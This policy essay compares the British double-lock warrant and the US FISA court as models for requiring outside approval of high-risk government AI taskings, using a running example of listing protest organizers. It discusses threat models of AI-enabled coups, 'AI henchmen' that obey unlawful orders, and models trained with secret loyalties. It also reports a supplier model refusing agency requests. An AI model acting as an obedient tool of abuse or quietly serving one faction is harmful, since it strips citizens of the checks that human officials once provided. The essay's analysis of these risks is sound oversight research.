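# Double-lock warrants and surveillance courts as models for authorizing government AI

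## What would it mean to need a second branch's approval before a government AI acts?

Most democracies divide public power among three branches. The legislature makes the laws, the courts interpret them, and the executive carries them out. The executive consists of the president or prime minister and the ministries, police, intelligence services and armed forces underneath. For most of its work, it needs nobody's permission in advance, but if it breaks the law, a court or parliament may say so later.

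Secret surveillance is an exception. In Britain, a minister's warrant for the most intrusive kinds of surveillance takes effect only once a Judicial Commissioner, a serving or former senior judge, approves it. This rule is called the double lock. In the United States, the government must seek approval for much of its foreign-intelligence surveillance from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (the FISA court), which Congress created in 1978. Approval comes first because people whose phones the state is secretly tapping do not know it and cannot complain, so a check that depended on complaints would rarely operate.

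Some legal scholars and AI researchers now argue that the executive should need comparable consent before it puts AI systems to their most dangerous uses. Government AI is any AI system that an executive agency uses to do the state's work. It ranges from a simple program that sorts benefit claims to an "AI agent", which *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) defines as a system that can perform computer-based tasks as competently as a human expert. A tasking is an official instruction to such a system to do a piece of work or take an action. A second lock is an approval that an executive decision needs from a body outside the executive before it can take effect. Two signatures inside one ministry do not make a second lock, because both signatories answer to the same minister. Even a fully independent inspector who reads the logs a year later does not provide one,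 because the decision has already taken effect.

Requiring a second branch's approval for all government AI would be unworkable. The US government's own inventory listed 3,611 AI uses across the executive branch in April 2026, with 1,818 of them deployed or in pilot, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*. The case for requiring approval applies to only a small part of that list. In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe (2026) suggests criminal investigation, domestic intelligence, prosecution and the use of the military at home as candidates, and would exempt many agencies.

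### A protest and a list

Suppose an interior ministry faces a large protest against the government. An official instructs an AI system to combine tax and travel records with message data and list the protest's organizers. Analysts from several agencies would need weeks to do this, but the system might finish in an afternoon.

O'Keefe's imagined ministry combines familiar practices. Its system merges information the state already holds lawfully or can buy, from camera footage to mortgage applications, then looks for possible crimes, obtains warrants for more information and recommends whom to prosecute. It might catch many criminals, but a malicious government could also point it at opponents and away from allies, and selective prosecution is usually hard to prove. Scott (2026), writing for a privacy group in *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data*, says the US government already wants to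 use AI to analyze Americans' data that it bought from brokers or swept up in foreign surveillance, all without a warrant.

Under Section 702 of US surveillance law, the FISA court approves yearly programmes aimed at foreigners abroad. Tech Policy Press reports that in 2022 the government told the court that the FBI had misused this authority 278,000 times, and that the searches, which human staff ran with ordinary software, covered Black Lives Matter protesters.

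### The loss of human refusal

The case for a second lock begins with the fact that rulers need people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse, stall or tell the press. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organization Forethought, calls this reluctance a crucial check on power throughout history. Even a dictator depends on soldiers and civil servants, and that dependence spreads power. One of the report's examples is the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when President Nixon ordered the dismissal of the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general and his deputy both left office rather than carry out the order. The next in line dismissed the prosecutor, but the outcry forced Nixon to accept a new one.

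O'Keefe explains that subordinates resist because their values and interests differ from the president's and because they have their own duty to obey the law. They also lack many of the legal protections that a president enjoys, so carrying out an unlawful order puts them personally at risk. A Lawfare essay on AI and executive power quotes the law professor Jack Goldsmith, who called the threat of criminal sanction for subordinates "a very powerful check on executive branch officials".

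None of this applies to software. An AI system cannot be fired or imprisoned, and unless the law requires otherwise, a government can have it built to obey. *Law-Following AI* uses the term "AI henchmen" for government agents that would carry out unlawful orders. O'Keefe discusses the problem under the heading "scalable subordinates". A wicked official can do only limited damage alone, but one AI system may eventually do the work of a whole bureaucracy. He compares this with the Senate's power to confirm senior officials, which covers only the top of the organizational chart because the Senate could never vet everyone. If a few systems did nearly all of a department's work, their design would matter at least as much as the choice of the department's head. He proposes requiring a vote of Congress before each major deployment.

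Replacing officials with AI would remove people who might leak as well as people who might refuse. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) notes that the public learned of the My Lai massacre, the abuses at Abu Ghraib and the surveillance programmes that Edward Snowden exposed because insiders spoke up. Engineers will have to build government AI to keep secrets, so by default it will report nothing, and officials may come to prefer it for their most controversial work. Davidson and colleagues add that governments seldom use many of their legal powers because they lack the staff, and that cheap AI labour would let a leader use those powers to the full, or only against opponents.

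In the ministry's case, there is no longer a tax clerk to ask why anyone wants these records, or an analyst to mention the job to a reporter. The list also weakens another check, the threat of unrest. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how step-by-step adoption of AI could erode human influence, describes protest and unrest as the population's last resort against a state that stops responding to the public. A government that can predict unrest and shut it down early has less reason to respond.

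The human check is easy to overrate. Davidson and colleagues themselves count more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, in which enough soldiers or officials went along or stood aside. Resistance also isn't always good. A civil servant who stalls an elected government's lawful policy uses the same power as one who blocks a crime, and O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter concede that reasonable people differ on how much bureaucratic friction is proper. The argument still holds, because it requires only that refusal has sometimes worked and that an obedient AI workforce would remove that check.

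The timing is less certain. The Forethought report, published in April 2025, is about systems that surpass top human experts, and it says that coup risk on this scale would require AI far beyond what then existed. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter think that existing systems, or systems now in development, could already produce many of the harms they describe. Compiling a list of protest organizers belongs with these nearer harms, because it takes persistent matching of records more than exceptional intelligence.

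*Law-Following AI* proposed, roughly, building AI systems to refuse illegal orders. O'Keefe, its lead author, still favours this but now says that it cannot be enough. The law has gaps, capable systems will be good at finding them, and whatever a gap allows is legal by definition. Davidson and colleagues also want AI that follows the law, but somebody has to settle what the law requires when authorities disagree. If the system follows the private intentions of those who wrote its rules, they gain enormous power, and if it defers completely to a committee of interpreters, the committee could stage a coup. To limit that danger, any second approver should be able to stop a tasking but not to start one.

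Someone outside the executive must review the order and also check that the AI system is what the executive claims. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, worries about "secret loyalties", meaning training that makes a model quietly advance one actor's interests wherever it can. It observes that the only agencies in a position to look for them in government AI belong to the executive, which has both the means and the motive to create such loyalties. Davidson and colleagues would require several senior officials to approve orders to military AI, with the possibility of a judicial veto.

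A lock of this kind would restore only part of the check that human employees provided. One approver reviewing a file would replace many employees who could each refuse at any point in the work. The approver may also have fewer grounds for refusing. Ghiotto (2025), who writes on the military as the final check on a president, notes that the duty to disobey applies only if the order is in fact unlawful. Human staff also resist lawful orders that disgust them. If the ministry has legal authority to read all three sets of records, an approver who checks only legality will approve the list that the tax clerk might have refused to help with.

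### Five choices in the design of a lock

The drafters of a second lock must first decide what the approver approves. Under case-by-case authorization, the ministry would have to seek approval for the particular protest and records involved. Under programmatic approval, the approver would accept a set of rules for, say, "threat analysis at public gatherings", and officials would then apply the rules themselves. Section 702 is programmatic. Just Security explains that the FISA court approves the procedures but plays no part in deciding whom the National Security Agency targets. Programmatic approval suits large volumes of work, but it might mean that nobody outside the ministry ever sees the instruction to list the organizers. A third option is to approve the AI system itself, once, before anyone uses it. O'Keefe would have Congress act at that level.

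The drafters must then specify who approves. Judges have secure tenure and experience weighing intrusion against need, but they may not understand how the AI system works. Legislators have a mandate from voters, but in many countries the majority belongs to the same party as the minister. A specialist commission could hire engineers, but it would depend on whoever appoints its members and funds it.

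How closely the approver examines a decision can matter more than who the approver is. Under a judicial-review standard, the approver asks whether the minister's decision was lawful and reasonable. Under merits review, the approver decides afresh whether the action should go ahead. For example, a minister might justify listing every organizer by arguing that a few violent people may be hiding among them. A reasonable minister might believe that, so the tasking could pass the lighter test. A judge reviewing the merits could share the concern and still reject the list as the wrong response.

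Whatever test the approver applies, the decision depends on the facts in the file. Surveillance hearings are ex parte, so the approver hears only one side, because telling the target would defeat the purpose. The usual remedy is a duty of candour, which requires the applicant to disclose facts that count against its own request. Here the ministry would have to disclose that it does not suspect most of the people on the future list of any offence. It would also have to describe the machine, including its error rate and who may operate it, which is unlike anything a traditional warrant application has had to cover.

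The last question is what happens after a refusal. The rules might let the minister appeal, narrow the request and try again, or act first in an emergency and seek approval afterwards. Each route has legitimate uses, but each can also be used to get around the double lock. Davidson and colleagues expect scrutiny to weaken in wars and other crises, which is when a government would use the emergency route. An approval also needs an end date after which the activity must stop. Section 702 lapsed in June 2026, but Just Security reports that the programme continued under the court's earlier approvals.

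### Where the comparison with warrants may fail

A warrant names a phone, a house, or at least a type of communication, and it runs for a fixed time, so a judge can picture what will happen after signing it. An instruction to an AI such as "List the organizers" specifies a result but not the method. The system might classify someone as an organizer because they paid for coaches or sent a private message about banners. Those choices determine who is listed, but nobody has made them when the judge reviews the application.

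The task may also change as it runs. Travel records might show that many of the protesters belong to one trade union, and the system might go on to examine the union's finances. A human investigator would normally see that this needed a new warrant. A partial answer already exists for "reverse searches", in which the police start from a place or a search term and ask a company for everyone who matches it. The Regulatory Review's *The Fourth Amendment Gap in the National AI Framework* (2026) points to model legislation that would require escalating judicial approval at each stage of such a search. This works only if legislators can name the stages beforehand. They can do so for a reverse search, since the police usually begin with anonymous matches and ask for names later. But an AI agent that plans its own steps may move from one kind of intrusion to another with no obvious point at which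 to stop for approval.

Warrants mostly control how the state obtains information, but the interior ministry or another part of government may already hold tax and travel records that it collected properly. The harm comes from combining those records, and a rule that covers only collection would not require a judge to review that step.

And some tasks affect no identifiable person. If the ministry asked the same system to forecast which towns will see protests next month, the answer would contain no names. A judge trained to ask whether an intrusion on a particular person is justified would have nobody to ask about, even though a government would need such a forecast to shut down protests before they start.

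## What approval does high-stakes government AI need today?

Until June 2026, American military and intelligence agencies worked under the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, which President Biden issued in October 2024. A companion document, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), set out the detailed rules. President Trump has since rescinded them, but they show what approval inside the executive branch can look like.

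The framework applied to AI in "national security systems", roughly the government's computer systems for intelligence, military and classified work. It banned some uses outright. Agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised rights such as free speech or assembly, to infer someone's religion or politics from biometric data alone, or to make the final decision on an asylum claim. They also had to keep a human involved in any action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Other bans were conditional. An agency could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike, for example, but only after rigorous testing and with trained staff overseeing the estimates.

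Below its bans, the framework had a category of "high-impact" uses, where the AI's output would be a principal basis for a decision that could seriously endanger national security, civil rights or safety. Certain activities were presumed to be high-impact, including real-time biometric tracking for military or police action and labelling a person as a suspected terrorist or other security threat. Each agency reviewed its own uses and decided which met the definition.

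### One use, from proposal to waiver

Suppose an American security agency had wanted the list of protest organizers. The framework prohibited the task if the agency's only reason was that these people had organized a protest. But the ban depended on the word "solely". An official who added that some organizers might be violent could describe the same task as identifying security threats, a high-impact use that the framework allowed with safeguards. The agency itself decided which description was right.

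The agency then had to write a risk and impact assessment, stating the system's purpose, showing that AI suited the task better than the alternatives, listing the ways it might fail and checking the quality of the data. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, the agency was not supposed to go ahead. Staff also had to test the system in realistic conditions, look for bias against particular groups, train the operators and guard against people trusting the system too much.

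Next, a reviewer who had not worked directly on the system's development evaluated it. Agencies had to arrange this only "to the extent practicable", and the reviewer could be the chief AI officer, a senior official whom every agency had to appoint to oversee its use of AI. The evaluation went to a governance board of senior officials from the same agency, chaired by the chief AI officer or that officer's designee, so one person could write the evaluation and lead the board that received it. Agencies also needed a procedure for sending the riskiest uses to senior leaders for approval.

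Suppose the protest is on Saturday and proper testing would take a month. The chief AI officer could waive the testing requirement after consulting a civil liberties officer or another relevant official. The waiver required only a written finding that testing would be an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", increase certain risks, or gravely damage national security. It lasted up to a year and could be renewed.

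This power covered only the safeguards, so no waiver could lift one of the bans. The chief AI officer could not delegate it, had to tell the agency's leadership immediately, and had three days to inform the head of the department and the president's national security adviser.

Everyone who signed off in this process worked for the president, and outsiders learned of the decisions only later. The public was to receive a yearly count of waivers, and civil liberties officers had to describe each waiver in the reports to Congress that an existing statute requires. Neither the public nor Congress could hold up the use of the AI. No one could sue an agency for violating the framework, because it expressly created no enforceable rights.

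### What replaced the framework

Shortly after taking office in January 2025, President Trump ordered officials to terminate his predecessor's measures for regulating advanced AI models (Klare, 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*). The 2024 national security memorandum nevertheless remained in place until 5 June 2026, when the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded it and its "associated guidance". NSPM-11 does not name the framework, but the framework existed to carry out a section of the 2024 memorandum, so it was almost certainly rescinded too.

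The administration's main complaint was that earlier presidents had imposed "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), promises responsible use and clear lines of accountability alongside faster adoption. NSPM-11 itself forbids agencies from using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", and it holds commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance. It does not list high-impact uses or set minimum safeguards for them.

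Those may come later, because NSPM-11 gave the White House budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, 90 days to issue a new policy for governing AI in national security systems. The policy is supposed to include reporting requirements and to match the rules for civilian agencies where appropriate. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Executive Office of the President, 2025) sets those civilian rules, which also require chief AI officers and risk management for high-impact uses. The new regime could therefore closely resemble the old one, though part of it may be secret, since a classified annex was due by the same deadline.

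Observers disagree about the direction of the change. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to civil liberties, while Klare sees a more cautious, custodial approach to AI than the administration took in 2025. NSPM-11 calls for testing and for systems that the government can control. These requirements protect the government from unreliable machines and suppliers, but they do little for the people the systems are used on. On approval, EPIC has the stronger case for now, because the 2024 rules specifically banned tracking people for protesting, while the public text of NSPM-11 leaves officials to decide for themselves whether a list of organizers would be lawful.

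### The review of autonomous weapons

The 2024 framework left autonomous weapons to a separate Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023. Under the directive, senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before its development and deployment, unless a specific exemption applies. This review is in addition to the testing and oversight that every weapon goes through.

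The officials who conduct the review belong to the department that wants the weapon, and the department can waive the directive's requirements. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* provides for notifying Congress of such waivers, but a notice does not let legislators refuse them.

The directive is also under revision. NSPM-11 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the department would manage the risks if the new version shortened testing or weakened commanders' ability to exercise human judgment over the use of force. The deadline passed on 3 September 2026, apparently without a public announcement of a new version, although the department may have issued one quietly. A Senate panel has approved its own rules, according to the Arms Control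 Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but the panel's vote alone does not make them law.

### When the supplier says no

In 2026 the most visible limit on the Pentagon's use of AI came from a private company. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted Anthropic's Claude models to be available for "all lawful uses". MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that Anthropic objected to their use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. When negotiations broke down, Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the department would designate the company a supply chain risk, and he issued the formal determination on 3 March. The designation lets the department keep Anthropic's products out of its contractors' work.

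Hegseth made designations under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. In California, Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March. Her court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August and made the injunction permanent. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court found that the designation was invalid under the first statute and that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy.

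The company lost its other case on 25 September, when the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The outcomes differed largely because the statutes are worded differently. As Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains, the first law is about the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system, while the second covers "any person". The majority therefore concluded that the government did not need to show hostile intent. The dissenting judge thought the second law required it too.

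The majority also applied a lenient test. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says the court asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and read ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake. The department cited a case in which Claude refused to answer questions from an agency's researchers, and Anthropic's claim that one possible operation would breach its terms of use. It argued that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during active operations. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer point out that Anthropic later resolved the refusals. Seventeen former national security officials told the court that the department had announced its decision before finding reasons for it.

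On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that the court would probably grant it. In the meantime, the second designation remains in effect.

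A supplier's terms, unlike a chief AI officer's decision, are outside the executive's control, but they are still a poor substitute for a second lock. A company can drop a restriction to win a contract, and the government can buy from a competitor that never asked for one. The department also fairly objects that voters did not choose Anthropic to decide which lawful operations may go ahead. That objection is much weaker against a court or a legislature, which has public authority to refuse.

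The lawsuits did not provide the missing approval either. Judges decided whether Hegseth could exclude a supplier, and neither case required them to approve a particular surveillance task or weapon. Suppliers may now be less willing to set limits. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) notes that the ruling could let the government act against domestic companies whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. NSPM-11 goes further, telling agencies to ensure that no company can disable or block an AI system their personnel depend on. That instruction covers companies and adversaries, so it would not by itself rule out a lock held by a court.

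### Britain's rules follow the data

Under the Investigatory Powers Act, British intelligence agencies need a double-lock warrant for the most intrusive ways of obtaining data. The Act has no separate warrant for AI. An agency that lawfully holds travel records and messages does not need a judge to approve the specific decision to analyze them with AI. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which houses the Judicial Commissioners, also inspects the agencies that use surveillance powers, but inspections come too late to serve as a second lock.

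*Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published by the campaign group Privacy International in November 2026, concludes that the Act leaves "serious gaps" in the regulation of AI. It also finds that intelligence agencies can obtain exemptions from safeguards in data protection, human rights and equality law. The group wants stronger safeguards and outright bans on some uses, especially in automated decision-making.

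Privacy International's legal findings are better supported than its account of what the agencies do. Because the agencies work in secret, it had to piece that account together from leaks, procurement notices and public statements, and it says only that they "likely" use AI for things such as profiling and sentiment analysis. The agencies publicly describe milder uses. In 2024 the heads of MI6 and the CIA wrote that AI helped their staff summarize material, generate ideas and find key information in large amounts of data, and that they were training it to test the security of their own operations. Both accounts could be true, since software that finds key information for an analyst could also find the organizers of a protest.

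None of the American or British rules described here requires a court to approve giving a task to an AI system. A court may have to approve the collection of the data, or may hear a lawsuit years later, but the executive decides whether to use the system.

### Mistakes and abuses

Keeping approval inside an agency has good reasons behind it. Its officials can decide in hours and already have security clearances. They can question the engineers, run the system on real data and see what it produces, while an outside group such as Privacy International has to guess. If a model is bad at matching names across databases, a test team inside the agency is probably best placed to notice.

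This depends on the agency having enough qualified people, and the Pentagon may not. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, of officials working on ten military AI projects. Four of the ten said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The office that helps teach these principles had filled only three of its ten approved posts by February. A survey of ten projects out of more than 300 cannot show how common these problems are, and some of the projects were at an early stage. Still, officials skipped steps even though the department had told them the principles mattered.

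More staff would help with that, but would not fix the chief AI officer's conflicting duties. Under the 2024 framework, the same official had to promote the benefits of AI, remove barriers to its use, assess its risks and decide on waivers. An officer who refused too often would fail at part of the job and frustrate the superiors who could replace them.

Internal approval is much better at catching mistakes than at stopping abuse by the people in charge. An agency head who wants an accurate system has good reason to listen when a tester reports that it keeps naming the wrong people. But if the head wants a list of the government's opponents, the tester's report only helps make that list more accurate. The president can also change the rules alone, as happened in June 2026, when the president withdrew the 2024 bans and safeguards without a vote in Congress or a court ruling.

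## How does the British double lock work, and how closely does the judge look?

Until 2018, a British minister could order the interception of someone's messages without a judge's approval. Retired judges audited the agencies, mostly afterwards. Under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, judges began reviewing warrants in advance, and by December 2018, according to IPCO's *Safeguards governing investigatory powers now in effect* (2018), every warrant for these powers needed a Judicial Commissioner's approval.

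How much protection this gives depends largely on one phrase in section 23 of the Act. Commissioners must apply "the same principles" as a court hearing a judicial review, the ordinary procedure for challenging a government decision. Lawyers disagreed about what the phrase meant before the Act passed.

### One warrant, step by step

Suppose MI5, Britain's domestic security service, suspects a man of planning violence at Saturday's protest and wants to read his messages. It needs a targeted interception warrant. Only a few officials can apply for one, including the heads of the intelligence services, the National Crime Agency and certain police forces.

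MI5 applies to the Home Secretary, who must conclude that the warrant is necessary for national security, for preventing or detecting serious crime, or for the country's economic well-being where that bears on national security. The Home Secretary must also conclude that the warrant is proportionate, meaning that what the agency hopes to achieve justifies the intrusion. If the Home Secretary is not convinced on both points, the application goes no further.

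If the Home Secretary agrees, a Judicial Commissioner reviews both conclusions. Section 23 requires the commissioner to review them carefully enough to satisfy the privacy duties in section 2 of the Act. According to the High Court's *Overview of Relevant Legislation* (2019), those duties require the commissioner to consider whether less intrusive means could reasonably achieve the same result, and whether the information is especially sensitive, such as the identity of a journalist's sources. IPCO's *Authorisations* explains that commissioners ask the agency for more information when an application is unclear.

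A commissioner who refuses must give the Home Secretary written reasons. The Home Secretary can then ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, the senior judge who heads IPCO, to decide. If the head of IPCO also refuses, or made the original refusal, section 23 allows no further appeal. MI5 would have to drop the request or submit a better one.

A minister can appeal a refusal to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, but nobody can ask the Commissioner to reconsider an approval, because the suspect does not know about the warrant. If he later suspects surveillance, he can complain to a special tribunal, but by then MI5 will have read the messages. In an emergency, the minister can issue the warrant first and seek the judge's approval afterwards.

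### Which powers need the lock

Besides interception, the double lock covers "equipment interference", the Act's term for hacking phones and computers. It also covers the bulk powers, which let intelligence agencies collect communications or data in large quantities, and the keeping of bulk personal datasets, which are mostly about people of no interest to the agencies. Notices that oblige companies to help with surveillance must also go through the double lock.

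What the judge sees varies a great deal among these powers. MI5's request names one man. A bulk warrant instead lists the "operational purposes" for which analysts may examine the material. The judge approves those purposes, and the analysts then choose what to look at. This is programmatic approval, but an agency normally needs a separate targeted examination warrant to pick out the content of intercepted messages by reference to someone known to be in Britain.

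Warrants can also cover groups whose members the agency cannot yet name. The High Court's overview describes hacking warrants against people who "share a common purpose", a phrase that could easily fit the organizers of a protest. The agency must name or describe as many of them as is reasonably practicable. Commissioners have taken a particular interest in these requests, and IPCO said in its annual report for 2018 that they were checking whether each operation had well-defined limits and a foreseeable scope. An AI tasking would need the same check, since "list the organizers" also describes people by what they do before their names are known.

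The lock does not cover communications data, the record of who contacted whom, when and from where. Police requests for it go to trained officials at IPCO, who are independent of the police but not judges. Some public authorities can approve less intrusive methods internally. Using AI to analyze lawfully held data needs no separate warrant. An intelligence agency does need a warrant to keep and examine a bulk dataset of travel records, but the judge may approve a class of such datasets without hearing about any particular search.

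If the target of an interception is a member of Parliament or of a devolved legislature, the prime minister must also approve the warrant. This "triple lock" prevents the prime minister from later claiming ignorance of the decision. However, it adds no independence, because the prime minister belongs to the same branch as the Home Secretary and may lead the party that the target opposes. The Judicial Commissioner is still the only approver outside the executive.

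Parliament adjusted these rules in the Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024. Certain other ministers can now stand in for the prime minister in urgent cases when the prime minister is incapacitated or cannot reach secure communications. The Act also created lighter rules for datasets in which people have little or no reasonable expectation of privacy. Anderson (2023), in *Independent review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, had called a "light touch" regime of this kind the most substantial of the government's proposals.

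Under the lighter rules, an intelligence agency authorizes the dataset without a minister. A Judicial Commissioner must approve, but once the commissioner has approved a category of datasets, the agency can add new ones to it without further approval. The same Act left the test in section 23 unchanged but tightened the rules for datasets that outside organizations hold. An intelligence agency now needs a double-lock warrant before it examines them on those organizations' systems.

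### Why Britain kept the minister

The double lock was a compromise. In 2015, two years after Edward Snowden's leaks, three reviews of surveillance powers all considered the powers vital but disagreed about who should authorize their use.

David Anderson, a barrister who was then the government's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, wrote the most influential of the three, *A Question of Trust*. *New Approaches to Intelligence Oversight in the U.K.* (Anderson, 2018) calls the report a blueprint for the 2016 Act, but Parliament rejected his plan for judicial commissioners to authorize all interception warrants in place of ministers.

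Defenders of the old system said that ministers answered to Parliament for the warrants they signed, but Anderson found that ministers were "rarely, if ever" held politically accountable for them, according to the Independent Surveillance Review, which a panel at the Royal United Services Institute conducted in the same year. He also thought that judges would improve public confidence. The Law Gazette's *Should judges rather than ministers sign interception warrants?* notes that American service providers were also more likely to respect a warrant from a judge than one from a minister.

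Even Anderson's plan left ministers some control over warrants concerning defence or foreign policy. The minister would certify that the country's interests required the warrant, and the judge could depart from that certificate only on judicial-review principles. In a passage that Privacy International quotes, Anderson called this "an extremely high test in practice", since judges are properly reluctant to second-guess foreign policy. The judge would still decide proportionality. The 2016 Act applied judicial-review principles to every warrant, and to proportionality as well, which helps explain why critics thought the government had weakened his plan.

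Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee wanted ministers to keep authorizing warrants. The Royal United Services Institute's panel proposed that judges authorize warrants about serious crime and ministers authorize those about national security. A judicial commissioner would review the minister's decision before the warrant took effect, unless the case was urgent. The double lock closely resembles the panel's proposal for national security warrants.

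Several people with inside experience also wanted a minister to decide. According to Hansard's *Investigatory Powers Debate* (2015), Lord Brown, a retired judge who had overseen the intelligence services, thought a minister's decision was preferable to a judge's warrant. In UK Parliament's *Joint Committee on the Draft Investigatory Powers Bill*, Sir Mark Waller, then the Intelligence Services Commissioner, said it was right for the minister to decide and for a judge then to review the decision, which is the sequence that became law.

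Anderson was right that Parliament can hardly question a minister about a particular warrant while the warrant is secret. But secrecy sometimes fails, and if a scandal breaks or an attack follows a refused warrant, MPs can summon the Home Secretary and demand a resignation. They have no comparable power over a judge, so keeping the minister in the process preserves this form of accountability. It does little for people under surveillance whose cases never become public, and they have to rely on the judge's approval for protection.

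### Can the judge overrule the minister?

The government published its draft bill on 4 November 2015. The same day, Lord Pannick, a leading barrister and non-party member of the House of Lords, pointed out that judicial review is usually about whether a decision was reasonable and followed proper procedures. He asked whether the judge could "countermand" a minister's decision if the judge considered the warrant unnecessary or disproportionate, and the value of the second lock depended on the answer.

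In Hansard's *Draft Investigatory Powers Bill Debate* (2015), Pannick asked what grounds a judge would have for refusing a warrant. Lord Bates, answering for the government, said that without the approval of both the judge and the minister "it simply cannot happen". Everyone agreed that a refusal would stop a warrant, but Bates did not address the grounds for refusal, which were the harder part of the question.

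The older test for judicial review comes from a 1948 case about a cinema in Wednesbury. A court applying this test overturns a decision on its substance only if no reasonable authority could have made it. If commissioners used this test, they would have to approve many warrants that they personally considered excessive.

English courts had also developed a stricter approach. The lecture *Substantive Principles of Administrative Law* (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2026) describes how the lawyers Jeffrey Jowell and Anthony Lester proposed proportionality as a principle of English law in the 1980s, while urging judicial restraint. The European Convention on Human Rights was not then part of domestic law. Since the Human Rights Act 1998 gave it domestic effect, judges have had to examine for themselves whether an interference with privacy is proportionate. "The same principles" as judicial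 review could therefore mean either the Wednesbury test or this closer examination.

Eight days after his question, Pannick (2015) wrote in *Safeguards provide a fair balance on surveillance powers* that criticism of the bill's judicial safeguards was unjustified. Another barrister, Tom Hickman, similarly expected the reference to judicial review to make no difference in substance, though he thought it "unfortunate in terms of clarity", as Karemba (2016) recounts in *The Investigatory Powers Bill*.

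In its paper *Draft Investigatory Powers Bill*, the law reform charity JUSTICE called for Parliament to explicitly require a full merits review of necessity and proportionality, arguing that powers used in secret need the greatest legal certainty. The law professor Christopher Forsyth also wanted clearer drafting, but he wanted it to leave national security decisions firmly with the executive. Writing for the think tank Policy Exchange, he expected judges to defer to the Home Secretary on these decisions, but feared that without clearer drafting they would be drawn into politics.

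The parliamentary committee that examined the draft accepted the judicial-review wording because it would give commissioners flexibility. Critics kept pressing, and while the bill was in the House of Commons the government amended the test to require commissioners to review each warrant with enough care to meet the Act's privacy duties. The amendment made a cursory check harder to defend, but the Act still did not define "the same principles".

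### How the commissioners answered

The first Investigatory Powers Commissioner, Sir Adrian Fulford, gave an answer before most of the new warrants began. IPCO (2018) published Advisory Notice 1/2018 on 8 March of that year to explain how commissioners would approach their decisions. According to Computer Weekly's *Regulator takes tougher line than expected on surveillance warrants*, the notice rejected the Wednesbury test. Commissioners would instead ask:

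- whether the objective is important enough to justify limiting a fundamental right
- whether the proposed measure is rationally connected to that objective
- whether a less intrusive measure could have been used
- whether the measure strikes a fair balance between the individual's rights and the community's interests, given how serious its consequences are

Under the notice's interpretation, the answer to Pannick's question is yes, and a commissioner can refuse a warrant as too intrusive even if a sensible minister wanted it. Anderson, whose own plan Parliament had rejected, said IPCO had "planted a flag on the government's lawn".

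The notice also told agencies to disclose facts that might undermine their case and to point out any novel or contentious reading of the law. Commissioners would look harder at new or controversial techniques, with help from technical experts and an independent barrister, and less closely at routine applications and renewals. They promised ministers "a very wide margin of judgment" on whether a warrant serves the aims of national security or foreign policy.

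IPCO said when it published the notice that the notice does not bind the commissioners, and a future commissioner could read section 23 more narrowly.

Better support came in 2019, when the campaign group Liberty challenged parts of the Act in the High Court. Singh and Holgate (2019), in *Liberty v SSHD & SSFCA*, recorded that a commissioner must consider "for himself or herself" whether an interference with privacy is proportionate. Both sides had accepted this, so the court did not have to decide the point. The government had a reason to accept it, because it was defending the Act's safeguards, and independent review by a commissioner made them look stronger. Still, after taking that position in court, government lawyers would find it awkward to tell a commissioner the opposite.

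### Three tests of the protest list

Suppose Parliament extended section 23 to AI taskings, and the interior ministry applied to have its AI system search tax, travel and message data for all 40 or so organizers on its list and everyone who helped them. An informant has told the ministry that three of the organizers discussed attacking the police.

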